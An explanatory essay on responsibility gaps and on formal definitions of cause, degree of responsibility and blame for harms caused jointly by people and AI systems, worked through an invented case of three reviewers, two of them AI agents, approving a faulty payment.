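# Computing blame, accountability and liability when people and AI systems cause harm together

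## What a responsibility gap in a group is

When several people, companies and AI systems cause a harm together, there may be no single member of the group who is responsible for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The idea matters to lawyers, who must work out who pays, and increasingly to computer scientists, some of whom have defined cause, blame and responsibility precisely enough for a program to apply the definitions. Their papers usually call the possible bearers of responsibility "agents". Since that word now also means a kind of software, "party" is a safer name for any person, company or AI system whose conduct is being assessed.

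The term "responsibility gap" has two meanings, which Naumov and Tao (2025) describe in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. In the first, the party that acted lacks moral agency, the capacity that makes it appropriate to blame someone. Small children and animals lack this capacity, and AI systems are usually thought to lack it too. In the second, the design of a collective procedure leaves no single participant answerable for what the group decided. This kind of gap can occur even in a committee made up entirely of competent adults.

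### When the machine cannot bear the blame

The older of the two meanings comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from a condition of control. A person is responsible for an action only if she knows the particular facts surrounding it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. This condition works well enough for ordinary machines. An operator who runs a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification.

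Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a growing class of cases in which no one has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. In his first example, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle drops into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for that loss and that society simply absorbs it. He then changes the example so that the vehicle learns. It stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that led there, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was appropriate and correctly implemented, and that the vehicle collected the decisive data itself after landing.

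Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, found that characterisation unclear and replaced it with two conditions. A responsibility gap exists when an autonomous system does something for which it would be unfair to blame anyone, and blame would be unfair because the system is autonomous.

Researchers disagree about whether any real case meets both conditions. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argued that autonomous weapons would. He imagined an aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Its programmers may have disclosed its limits and could not predict what it would learn, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The officer who launched it is harder to blame than a gunner who accepts that some shells stray, because the aircraft chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless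 it can suffer. Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to be blamed themselves. Königs replied with the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is to blame because she was careless, even though she could not steer the vehicle or predict what it would do. On this view, a machine's autonomy does not excuse negligence, recklessness or malice, and those who believe in gaps must explain what it does excuse. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, went further and denied that technology creates any gap, arguing that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of entity.

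Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, made a similar denial, arguing that either the harm is blameless or designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Königs's point about carelessness seems right, and it probably shows that many incidents people loosely call gaps are not gaps. It does not cover harm that occurs even though everyone took due care. Such harm looks much like the sandstorm on Mars, and much of the dispute is over whether to call it a gap or an accident. None of this addresses the other meaning of the term. Königs stipulates that his engineer designs, programs and operates the vehicle entirely alone, to keep groups out of the example.

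### When the group acted and no member answers

Naumov and Tao's running example is a group decision, the launch of American Minuteman II nuclear missiles. Under the launch rule, the President must authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart so that one officer cannot turn both. Naumov and Tao count a party as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, that party had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They call this counterfactual responsibility.

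Suppose the missiles are launched. The President could have prevented the launch by withholding the order, and either officer could have prevented it by not turning a key, so all three are responsible. This is diffusion of responsibility: two or more parties are each responsible, and each can point to the others. Now suppose the President gives the order but neither officer turns a key. Neither officer could have guaranteed a launch without the other, and the President could not have guaranteed one without both, so the same rule leaves a responsibility gap: nobody is responsible for the failure to launch.

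The definition also implies that a President who never gives the order is not counterfactually responsible for the absence of a strike, because the officers might have refused anyway. Many readers will find this strange, but Naumov and Tao accept it and note that the President would be responsible under a different notion, responsibility for "seeing to it" that something does not happen. Whether a procedure has a gap therefore depends on the definition of responsibility, so anyone who claims that it has one needs to say which definition they used.

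Diffusion and a gap call for different remedies because diffusion leaves a victim with several people to pursue and their excuses to sort out, while a gap leaves nobody to pursue. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), holds that AI mostly produces diffusion, which he calls abundance. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users who contributed are all answerable. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he argues that adding a second wrongdoer does not halve the first one's responsibility, and that a person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible. However, Kiener means a fairly thin kind of responsibility, an obligation to explain and justify oneself. This obligation can fall on people who did nothing wrong, so a dozen people may owe the family an explanation after a crash even if none of them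 deserves blame.

### Many hands

An investigator who sees many contributors and a bad result rarely knows at the outset whether she is looking at diffusion or at a gap. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits her analysis. She found the problem at four levels. Companies produce software without putting any one person in charge of all the decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules. The finished system depends on other software that may be unreliable. It also runs on hardware, so a failure may lie in the code, the machine or the connection between them.

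Machine learning increases the number of people involved at every level. Cooper and colleagues follow a model from the people who formulate the problem and choose the data, to those who train it and compare versions, to those who monitor it in use. Many developers also start from a model that another company trained, which was itself the work of many people. A bias introduced by the choice of data can grow at later stages, when the people who chose the data may be working somewhere else.

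Being unable to tell who is responsible is different from nobody being responsible, though the two are easily confused. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with the sinking of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise on 6 March 1987, which killed nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and another person had failed to check them. The designers had fitted no light in the captain's cabin, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Several people were responsible for the deaths, but it was hard to find out who was responsible for what, and to what degree. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes splitting the concept along this line, with one term for the difficulty of identifying whom to blame and another for control that is in the wrong place.

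The flash crash of 2010 is harder to classify. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes how trading programs from many companies interacted in a way that took more than a trillion dollars off the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. It treats the crash as a harm for which no one in particular was primarily responsible, and calls such cases "diffusion of responsibility", but the case it describes is closer to a gap. The gap is not complete, because in 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. Still, one trader's orders could hardly have erased a trillion dollars in value unless other firms' programs had reacted to them and to one another. Each of those firms can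 say, perhaps truthfully, that its own program did nothing unusual.

### Four questions that look like one

The question "Who is responsible?" can mean at least four different things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's classification and separates causal responsibility, duties that come with a role, legal liability and moral responsibility. A slightly different division is more useful for calculating who answers for a joint harm.

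| Notion | Question |
|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Did this party's conduct help to bring the outcome about? |
| Blame | Could the party have acted better, given what it knew or should have known? |
| Accountability | Must the party explain its conduct to someone entitled to judge it against a known duty? |
| Liability | Does the law oblige the party to pay for the harm or repair it? |

The wording for blame condenses two conditions that most philosophers accept and that Goetze (2022) sets out in *Mind the Gap*. The party must have had some control over whether the outcome occurred, and it must have known, or should have known, that the outcome could follow. The wording for accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, whose definition Cooper and colleagues adopt. Bovens treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum that can question the actor, pass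 judgment and perhaps impose sanctions. The forum could be a court, an oversight committee or, in some settings, a journalist. Anyone who uses his definition has to specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances.

Any two of the four can occur separately. In an example from *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a scientist with a fly in her eye stumbles, drops a tube of toxin and kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths but doesn't deserve blame for them. In Nissenbaum's comparison, a bullet helps cause a death but is accountable to nobody. A corporate officer may have to answer to a regulator for software she never touched, and an employer can be liable for a crash that its driver caused.

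A person can be accountable without being to blame. In an example invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams and reworked by Kiener, a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. He did nothing wrong, yet the parents may ask him what happened, and it would be callous of him to reply that the matter has nothing to do with him. A software company can be to blame without being liable if it releases careless work under terms of service that disclaim all damages, a pattern Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. A civil servant who must explain a failed project to a parliamentary committee is accountable without owing anyone money.

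Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a necessary condition of both moral responsibility and legal liability, so a calculation usually begins with the causal test. The employer's case does not quite fit this condition unless putting the driver on the road counts as one of the causes. Königs also distinguishes a legal obligation to compensate a victim from a moral one, and a person can have either without the other.

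### What makes a notion computable

A program could not settle any of the four questions as they stand. A notion of responsibility becomes computable when someone has specified its inputs, the form of its result, and a procedure for getting the result from the inputs, and has shown that the procedure finishes within the time people are able to wait.

Naumov and Tao's definition starts from the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In that form the principle is open to argument, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made it famous in a 1969 paper arguing that it is false. Naumov and Tao replace "could have done otherwise" with "had a strategy to prevent the outcome". Their procedure takes as input a tree of decision points, a list of the actions open to each party at each point, and a label on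 every ending. It works backwards from the endings, marking each point from which a given party can force a given result. It then outputs a possibly empty list of responsible parties for each ending.

The requirement people most often forget is running time. If 100 reviewers vote at once and each has two options, there are 2 to the power of 100 possible combinations of votes, or about 1.3 × 10 to the power of 30, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. If the rule is a simple threshold, counting the objections is enough, but other rules have no such shortcut. Even when the procedure is fast, its inputs can still be disputed. Somebody has to decide which actions were really open to a tired officer at the end of a shift, and the program accepts whatever that person enters.

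### Three reviewers and one payment

An invented case lets us compare definitions on the same facts. A technical fault has corrupted a supplier's bank details in a payment order, so they no longer match the supplier's invoice. Three reviewers examine the order: an AI agent from firm A, an AI agent from firm B and a human officer at firm C. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that takes actions through tools as well as answering questions. Each reviewer could have noticed the mismatch by comparing the order with the invoice. Each approves or objects without seeing the others' votes, and the payment stops if at least two object. All three approve, and $900,000 is lost.

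A structural causal model puts such a story into a form that a program can use. It consists of variables and of equations stating how the value of each variable depends on the others. Here A, B and C stand for the three votes, with the value 1 for an objection and 0 for an approval. F is 1 if the fault occurred and 0 if it did not. S is 1 if the payment stops and 0 if it goes through, and L is the loss in dollars. Two equations connect them:

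S = 1 if A + B + C ≥ 2, and S = 0 otherwise

L = 900,000 × F × (1 − S)

The fault and the three votes are inputs to the model. A fuller version would also derive the votes from other variables. It might set A = F × K, where K is 1 if firm A's agent compares the documents and 0 if it does not, so that the agent objects exactly when there is a mismatch and it has compared the documents. The simpler version is enough for questions about who made a difference.

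In the actual case, F is 1 and all three votes are 0, so the objections add up to 0, S is 0, and the loss is 900,000 × 1 × 1 = 900,000. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we set a variable directly to a new value, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate the result.

| Change to the facts | Objections | Payment stops? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No | $900,000 |
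| Firm A's agent objects | 1 | No | $900,000 |
| Firm B's agent objects | 1 | No | $900,000 |
| Firm C's officer objects | 1 | No | $900,000 |
| Any two reviewers object | 2 | Yes | $0 |
| The fault never occurs | 0 | No | $0 |

The simplest causal test counts something as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. By this test, none of the three reviewers in the table caused the loss, because it would still have happened if any one of them had voted differently. Removing the fault is the only single change that would have prevented the loss, but a fault does not count as a party. Naumov and Tao's definition gives the same result for the reviewers, because none of them could guarantee that the payment would be stopped whatever the other two did. Under both definitions, the loss is a gap in the second sense.

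The gap in this case depends on how many objections it takes to stop the payment. If one were enough, each reviewer could have prevented the loss alone, and the gap would become a diffusion of responsibility among the three. Replacing the two AI agents with human clerks would remove Matthias's worry about machines that cannot bear blame, but it would not change any figure in the table.

The case also fits neither of two categories that philosophers often use for joint harms. In Kiener's terms, an outcome is overdetermined when each of several causes was sufficient and none was necessary, as when two assassins' bullets would each have killed. It has joint causes when each was necessary and they were sufficient only together, as when two bullets kill only in combination. Here the payment needed two approvals and received three, so no single approval was either sufficient or necessary.

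Few people would accept that all three reviewers approved a visible error and yet none of them had anything to do with the loss. One response is to treat causation as a matter of degree, by counting how many other votes would have had to change before a given reviewer's vote decided the outcome. Computer scientists base their measure of "degree of responsibility" on this count. Another response is to look beyond the individual reviewers to the group they form or the firms that assigned them.

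## Measuring what each party caused

The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the act. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Under it, none of the three reviewers caused the bad payment, because no single objection would have stopped it. The test works well when one party's conduct was decisive, and the definitions below all give the same result in those cases. When no single party was decisive, their results differ from the test's and sometimes from one another's.

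### Applying the but-for test to a changed situation

In 2001, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed repairing the but-for test by applying it to a slightly changed version of events as well as to the actual one. They revised the proposal in 2005. Most of the argument since then has been about which changes to allow. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) adopts a strict rule under which an analyst may change the suspected cause and hold other variables at their actual values, but may not set any other variable to a value it did not have.

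In the formal version, M is a structural causal model and u is the context, meaning the background facts that fix the model's inputs. The outcome is φ, and X is one or more variables whose actual values are x. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. In this model and context, the suspected cause and the outcome both occurred.
- AC2: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some alternative values x′ and some set W of variables whose actual values are w. If we change X to x′ and freeze W at w, the outcome does not occur.
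- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, Halpern points out, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would have caused the fire too.

When X is a single variable and W is empty, AC2 is just the but-for test.

In the payment case, A, B and C are all 0 because all three reviewers approved. A = 0 alone satisfies AC1 but not AC2, because setting A to 1 produces only one objection, and freezing the other votes at 0 cannot produce a second. Setting both A and B to 1 produces two objections, which stops the payment and reduces the loss to zero, so A = 0 and B = 0 together satisfy AC2 with nothing frozen. They also satisfy AC3, because neither satisfies AC2 alone. These two approvals together are therefore an actual cause of the loss, as are those of A and C, and those of B and C. All three approvals together fail AC3, because any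 two are enough, so they are not an actual cause.

Each reviewer is therefore what Halpern calls part of a cause, not a cause alone, and he thinks this is often what people mean when they say "cause." The 2001 and 2005 versions would count each approval as a cause by itself, because they let the analyst suppose that another reviewer had objected. Allowing such suppositions can give odd results. In an example Halpern takes from Livengood, one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, and the older versions count only the 17 voters as causes of the win. If a third candidate is added who receives no votes, the two people who voted against the winner also become causes of the win, because the analyst may now imagine eight of the winner's supporters voting for the third candidate instead. The 2015 version does not have this problem.

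### How close each party came to deciding the outcome

Being part of a cause is still all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, had already made responsibility a matter of degree in 2004, using the older definition of cause:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's action decisive. If the action was already decisive, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If the action was not a cause, the degree is 0.

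Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. If five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the remaining six votes would have been decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In the payment case, firm A's agent would have held the deciding vote if firm B's agent had objected, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. The other two reviewers also have a degree of 1/2.

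| Case | Changes needed (k) | Degree for each party | Sum of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 1001–0 vote | 500 | 1/501 | 2.00 |
| Three approvals, two needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

In votes like these, if an outcome needs m votes and gets a votes, then k = a − m, so a program can find the degree by subtraction even with 100 reviewers.

The degrees are not shares of anything, as the last column shows. If a court charged each reviewer's firm half the loss, it would collect $1,350,000 for a loss of $900,000. The degree also doesn't measure voting power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the example of an election in which some voters control more votes than others. One voter has degree 1 because his bloc is decisive. Another voter who backed the same winner has degree 1/2, because her votes would become decisive if the first voter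 split his bloc 4–4.

Chockler and Halpern also use the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. The system cannot do without a component of degree 1, while a degree of 1/3 means that the system can survive two failures at once. The same calculation gives a less welcome result when the components are people with a duty to check. If eight more reviewers join the three, the rule changes to a simple majority, and all 11 approve without looking, then each reviewer's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/6, although nobody has behaved any better. An organisation could lower everyone's degree just by adding careless reviewers, which seems a good reason not to base a penalty on the degree alone.

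### Overdetermination, preemption and omission

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, begin with a real case of overdetermination, a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who had aimed a gun at the police. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him. The but-for test clears all three marksmen. Under Halpern's definition, the three shots together are the cause, and each has degree 1/3, because the other two would have to be absent before it became decisive. (The inquest found that the police had fired lawfully, so causal responsibility did not bring legal responsibility with it.)

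Lagnado and colleagues do not think that describing the outcome in more detail saves the but-for test. Without the first marksman's shot, the man would not have died in exactly the way he did, but the question was who caused his death, and the details of how he died do not affect that.

Preemption occurs when one cause produces an outcome before another cause that would have produced it too. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, the case looks just like the siege, and Suzy and Billy are treated equally. To tell them apart, we need two more variables, one for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. Billy's rock did not, so his variable is 0. If we freeze it at 0 and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw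 is a cause by itself. No choice of frozen variables makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw in this way, so his degree is 0.

Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on which situations the analyst allows. Chockler and Halpern first get 1, because the calculation changes only her throw. But the calculation also requires Billy's accurate throw to miss for no reason. If the analyst rules that out, the nearest situation in which Suzy is decisive is one where Billy does not throw, and her degree is 1/2.

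An omission is easier to handle, because a variable can represent something that did not happen. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, describe road works in which one contractor lays cables and another then surfaces the road. If the first does its job but the second never turns up, the second contractor's absence is a but-for cause of the failure, with a degree of responsibility of 1. The reviewers' approvals in the payment case are also partly omissions. In the fuller model, firm A's agent approves because it did not compare the order with the invoice.

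A causal model can count an omission as a cause only if somebody has included a variable for it, and even then people may disagree about what would have happened without the omission. In the siege case, the jury criticised the police for not considering whether to let the man's wife speak to him. It decided that this had not contributed to his death, but his family and friends thought it had.

### The lawyers' own repair

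The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed another answer to overdetermination in a 1985 article on tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Under his NESS test, an act is a cause of a harm if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. In the payment case, the fault and any two approvals were sufficient, but the fault and only one approval were not. Each reviewer's approval was therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, so each reviewer passes the test, as does each marksman at the siege.

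Preemption also requires care here. Billy's perfectly aimed throw looks sufficient to break the bottle, so someone applying the test carelessly would count him as a cause. To exclude him, a lawyer has to point out that Billy's rock never reached an intact bottle, which is the same detail the causal model had to include.

In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) used causal models to define a version of the NESS test and found conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time. Those conditions held in all the examples that he and Pearl had considered, so lawyers and computer scientists seem to identify much the same causes. But the NESS test gives only a yes or a no, so it cannot distinguish a voter in an 11–0 result from one in a 6–5 result.

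### Plans with many tasks

Votes are unusually easy to analyse. In a general causal model, the number of sets of variables that an analyst might freeze doubles with every variable added. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable's value is a cause is NP-complete under his 2015 definition, so a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Alechina and colleagues showed that deciding whether something is part of a cause is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), because a program has to find a set of variables that changes the outcome and then rule out every smaller set. Deciding whether a degree of responsibility reaches a given value is just as hard.

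They then showed that the problem is easier for team plans, which list the tasks, their order and who does each one. Their method turns a plan into a causal model with three main variables for each task: whether earlier work has made it possible, whether the assigned party intends to do it, and whether it gets done. A task gets done if it is possible and the party intends to do it. When the plan fails, the method looks for a set of missing intentions that caused the failure. A party's degree is the largest value of m/k that any cause allows, where m is the number of variables in the cause that the party controlled, and k is the number of variables in the cause plus any frozen ones.

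Suppose the surfacing contractor must also do a preliminary job before the other contractor can lay the cables, and none of the three tasks gets done. If the cable contractor was willing to work, the cause consists of the surfacing contractor's two failures, so the surfacing contractor has degree 2/2 = 1 and the cable contractor has degree 0. If the cable contractor was unwilling too, the degrees are 2/3 and 1/3. But no record can show whether someone would have done a job that never became possible. Alechina and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to the two cases, perhaps presuming that people were willing unless there is evidence otherwise.

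| Type of model | Is this set of events a cause? | Does this party's degree reach a given value? |
|---|---|---|
| Any causal model | Dᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Team plan | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Team plan with one way to enable each task | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which programmers usually regard as manageable. Dᵖ-complete problems combine an NP search with a check that some other search finds nothing. For the middle row, Alechina and colleagues assume a limit on how many preconditions a task can have. In the bottom row, the single cause of a failure is everyone's missing intentions, so the program only has to count them. A plan's failures are hard to attribute because of the backup routes that make the plan more reliable.

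### When chance plays a part

None of these models includes chance. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the NESS idea to parties that choose strategies in an uncertain world. A party is responsible for an outcome if its strategy and those of some group of other parties together guarantee the outcome, but the group's strategies alone do not.

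Mu and Najib quantify this using the example of two autonomous cars approaching a junction in snow. Neither brakes, so they crash. If a car had braked, it might still have failed to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's behaviour fixed and calculate the lowest probability of a crash that the remaining cars could have achieved.

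| Behaviour kept fixed | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both cars | 1 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Neither car | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |

They divide the responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages what each car adds over both orders in which the pair could form:

First car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

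The two cars' degrees of responsibility total 0.88. The remaining 0.12 is the risk of a crash even if both cars had braked, and neither car is responsible for it. The first car bears more responsibility because its braking was more likely to prevent the crash. If both cars brake and crash anyway, each has a degree of responsibility of 0, which fits the intuition that harm despite due care is an accident.

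The method gives each of the three reviewers 1/3. Any two approvals guarantee the loss, but one does not, because the other two reviewers could still have objected. These numbers add up to 1, unlike Chockler and Halpern's.

The calculation for each party goes through every possible group of the other parties, which means 524,288 groups when there are 20 parties. Mu and Najib prove that the memory required grows only polynomially, but this doesn't guarantee the same for running time. They also assume that a party's choice depends only on the current state of the world. That assumption suits a car at a junction better than an AI agent that keeps a record of its previous steps, and they leave strategies with memory to future work.

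### Whether people judge this way

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people's judgments follow Chockler and Halpern's formula. In a 2010 experiment, Gerstenberg and Lagnado asked participants to assign credit and blame to members of a four-player team, and the participants' answers correlated strongly with the formula's predictions. But every player had the same role. Participants could have produced much the same pattern by splitting the blame among everyone who failed, or by blaming players less when their task looked difficult.

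*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) distinguished between these explanations using a team with a target player, a substitute and two required players. The team won if both required players and at least one of the other two succeeded. In the first experiment, 83 education students in Jerusalem rated each player's blame for a loss on a seven-point scale. In the second, 61 psychology students in London did the same on a scale from 0 to 10. The table gives the blame assigned to the target player, who failed every time.

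| Who succeeded | Changes needed (k) | Predicted degree | Mean blame, Jerusalem | Mean blame, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| The substitute | 3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| One required player | 1 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| Both required players | 0 | 1 | – | 6.95 |

The second and third rows are the most informative. Exactly one teammate succeeded in each, so anyone who only split the blame among the players who failed would have given the target the same rating in both. Participants gave the target a clearly lower rating when the successful teammate was the substitute, as the formula predicts.

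The formula's other predictions did worse. Blame did not rise significantly above its level in the first row when one required player succeeded. It did rise when both succeeded, but only by about a fifth in London, although the formula predicts that it should triple. When all four players failed, the formula gives them equal degrees, yet participants blamed the two required players more. Zultan and colleagues think people also consider how many ways a player could become decisive, and a required player has more of them. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes the formula as matching people's judgments "at a qualitative level", which seems about right.

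Lagnado and colleagues later added a second factor, criticality, meaning how important a player seems to the team's success before anyone has acted. They report that a model with both factors fits the earlier results and those of a new experiment. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023), in *Making a positive difference*, found that judgments of criticality are closely linked to thinking about responsibility. In the 2012 experiments, students judged imaginary teams with no information about what anyone knew or intended, so the results are weak evidence about how a jury would treat a real loss in which some of the reviewers were AI agents.

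### Who chooses the variables

Critics of this approach object that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes, and in the payment case adding one variable changes it. Suppose the payment software opens the votes in the order A, B, C and releases the money as soon as it finds two approvals, so it never opens the officer's vote. The rule is unchanged, since the payment still stops exactly when two reviewers object. We can now add a variable for whether the software counted an approval from the officer, and its actual value is 0. If we hold it at 0 and change firm A's vote, only one approval remains and the payment stops. Firm A's approval is therefore a cause by itself, and so is firm B's. The officer's approval is no longer part of any cause, and her degree drops from 1/2 to 0. Firm C's lawyers would want that variable in the model, while the other firms' lawyers would call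 it a detail of the software.

In an example from Halpern with the same structure, lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. In the simplest model, the two together are the cause. If the model adds a variable for "the match started the fire without any lightning", the lightning becomes the only cause, and the arsonist is no longer part of any cause.

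The range of values a variable can take may also matter. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 definition, only A is a cause. Under the older definitions, B is also a cause if A could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if A could only have dumped 100 or nothing. Halpern admits that the right answer is unclear, but notes that the law would typically count B as contributing.

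He regards the dependence on variables as an advantage. A model includes a variable for how the fire started because somebody cares how it started, and a different question deserves a different answer. Lagnado and colleagues accept that the choice of variables reflects the modeller's goals, but point out that once the variables are chosen, the world determines which equations are correct. Firm C's lawyers, for example, can add a variable for the unopened vote only because the software really did leave it unopened.

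Another reply is to rank situations by how normal they are and ignore the abnormal ones. Halpern argued for this in 2008 after concluding that structural equations alone were not enough. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks rejoin further on. In a model with one variable for a train on the left track and another for a train on the right, her action counts as a cause of the train's arrival. This is because if we hold "no train on the left track" fixed and undo the switch, the train is on neither track and never arrives. A ranking would exclude that situation as absurd. It might also exclude the situation that made firm A's approval decisive, in which the software finds only one approval and still refuses to open the last vote. However, someone has to write the ranking, and the situation that singled out Suzy also seems abnormal, because it required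 an accurate throw to miss for no reason.

None of these replies removes the modeller's discretion, and Halpern says he knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is the right one. The formal approach does offer a written list of variables that the other side can challenge, though this benefit is modest when the modeller works for one of the parties. An investigator could ask each side for its own model and report the range of results, which for the officer would run from 0 to 1/2.

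## Judging blame from beliefs and costs

A party can cause harm without deserving blame, like the scientist who stumbled and dropped the toxin. Blame also depends on what the party knew and how much harm or trouble acting differently would have caused. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, few people would blame Bob for Tom's death. The causal models of the payment case record how the three reviewers voted, but not what each expected the others to do or how much trouble an objection would have caused.

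### The formula

The example of Bob and Tom comes from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The paper's definition starts from a party's epistemic state, a list of the ways the world might be, each with its probability before the party acts. It adds a utility function, which records how much the party values each possible result.

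For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, the degree of blame has three steps:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

blame(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

blame(a, φ) = the largest value of blame(a, a′, φ) over all alternatives a′

The first line measures how much more likely the action made the outcome than the alternative would have. The second reduces this figure if the alternative would have cost more than the action, where c is an action's expected cost in effort, time, danger or distress. N must be larger than the cost of any available action, and it sets how much costs count. A very large N makes them almost irrelevant. In Bob's case δ is 1, but if N is only just above the cost of dying, his blame is close to 0.

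The formula applies to one outcome at a time. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would reduce one person's risk of death to 0.2 without helping the other five. Leaving costs aside, a bystander who does nothing has a degree of blame of 0.8 for that person's death and 0 for each of the others. The degree of blame also doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, so a reviewer who approves a bad payment gets the same figure whether or not her colleagues stop it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore treat blame as one component of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention.

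### One reviewer's blame

Suppose firm C's officer knows about the fault and thinks each of the other two reviewers will object with probability p, independently of the other. If she approves, the payment goes through unless both others object, so the probability of a loss is 1 − p². If she objects, it goes through only if both others approve, which has probability (1 − p)². The difference is 2p(1 − p), the probability that exactly one of the others objects, in which case her vote decides the result.

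Ignoring cost, her blame is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.99 − 0.81 = 0.18 when p is 0.1. When p is 0, she expects the loss whatever she does, so her blame is 0.

Now suppose that objecting requires paperwork that takes $200 worth of her time, while approving costs nothing. With N = 1,000, the discount is (1,000 − 200)/1,000 = 0.8, and her blame at p = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.4. With N = 250 it falls to 0.1, and with N = 10,000 it is 0.49. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, and here that choice can put her blame almost anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

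Blame also depends on which alternatives were available. Suppose the officer could also have telephoned the supplier, at a cost of $600, and that the call would certainly have stopped the payment. With N = 1,000 and p = 0.1, her blame is 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144 relative to objecting, but 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 relative to telephoning. The formula uses the larger figure. Her blame would be 0.4 even when p is 0, because the call would stop the payment however anyone else voted.

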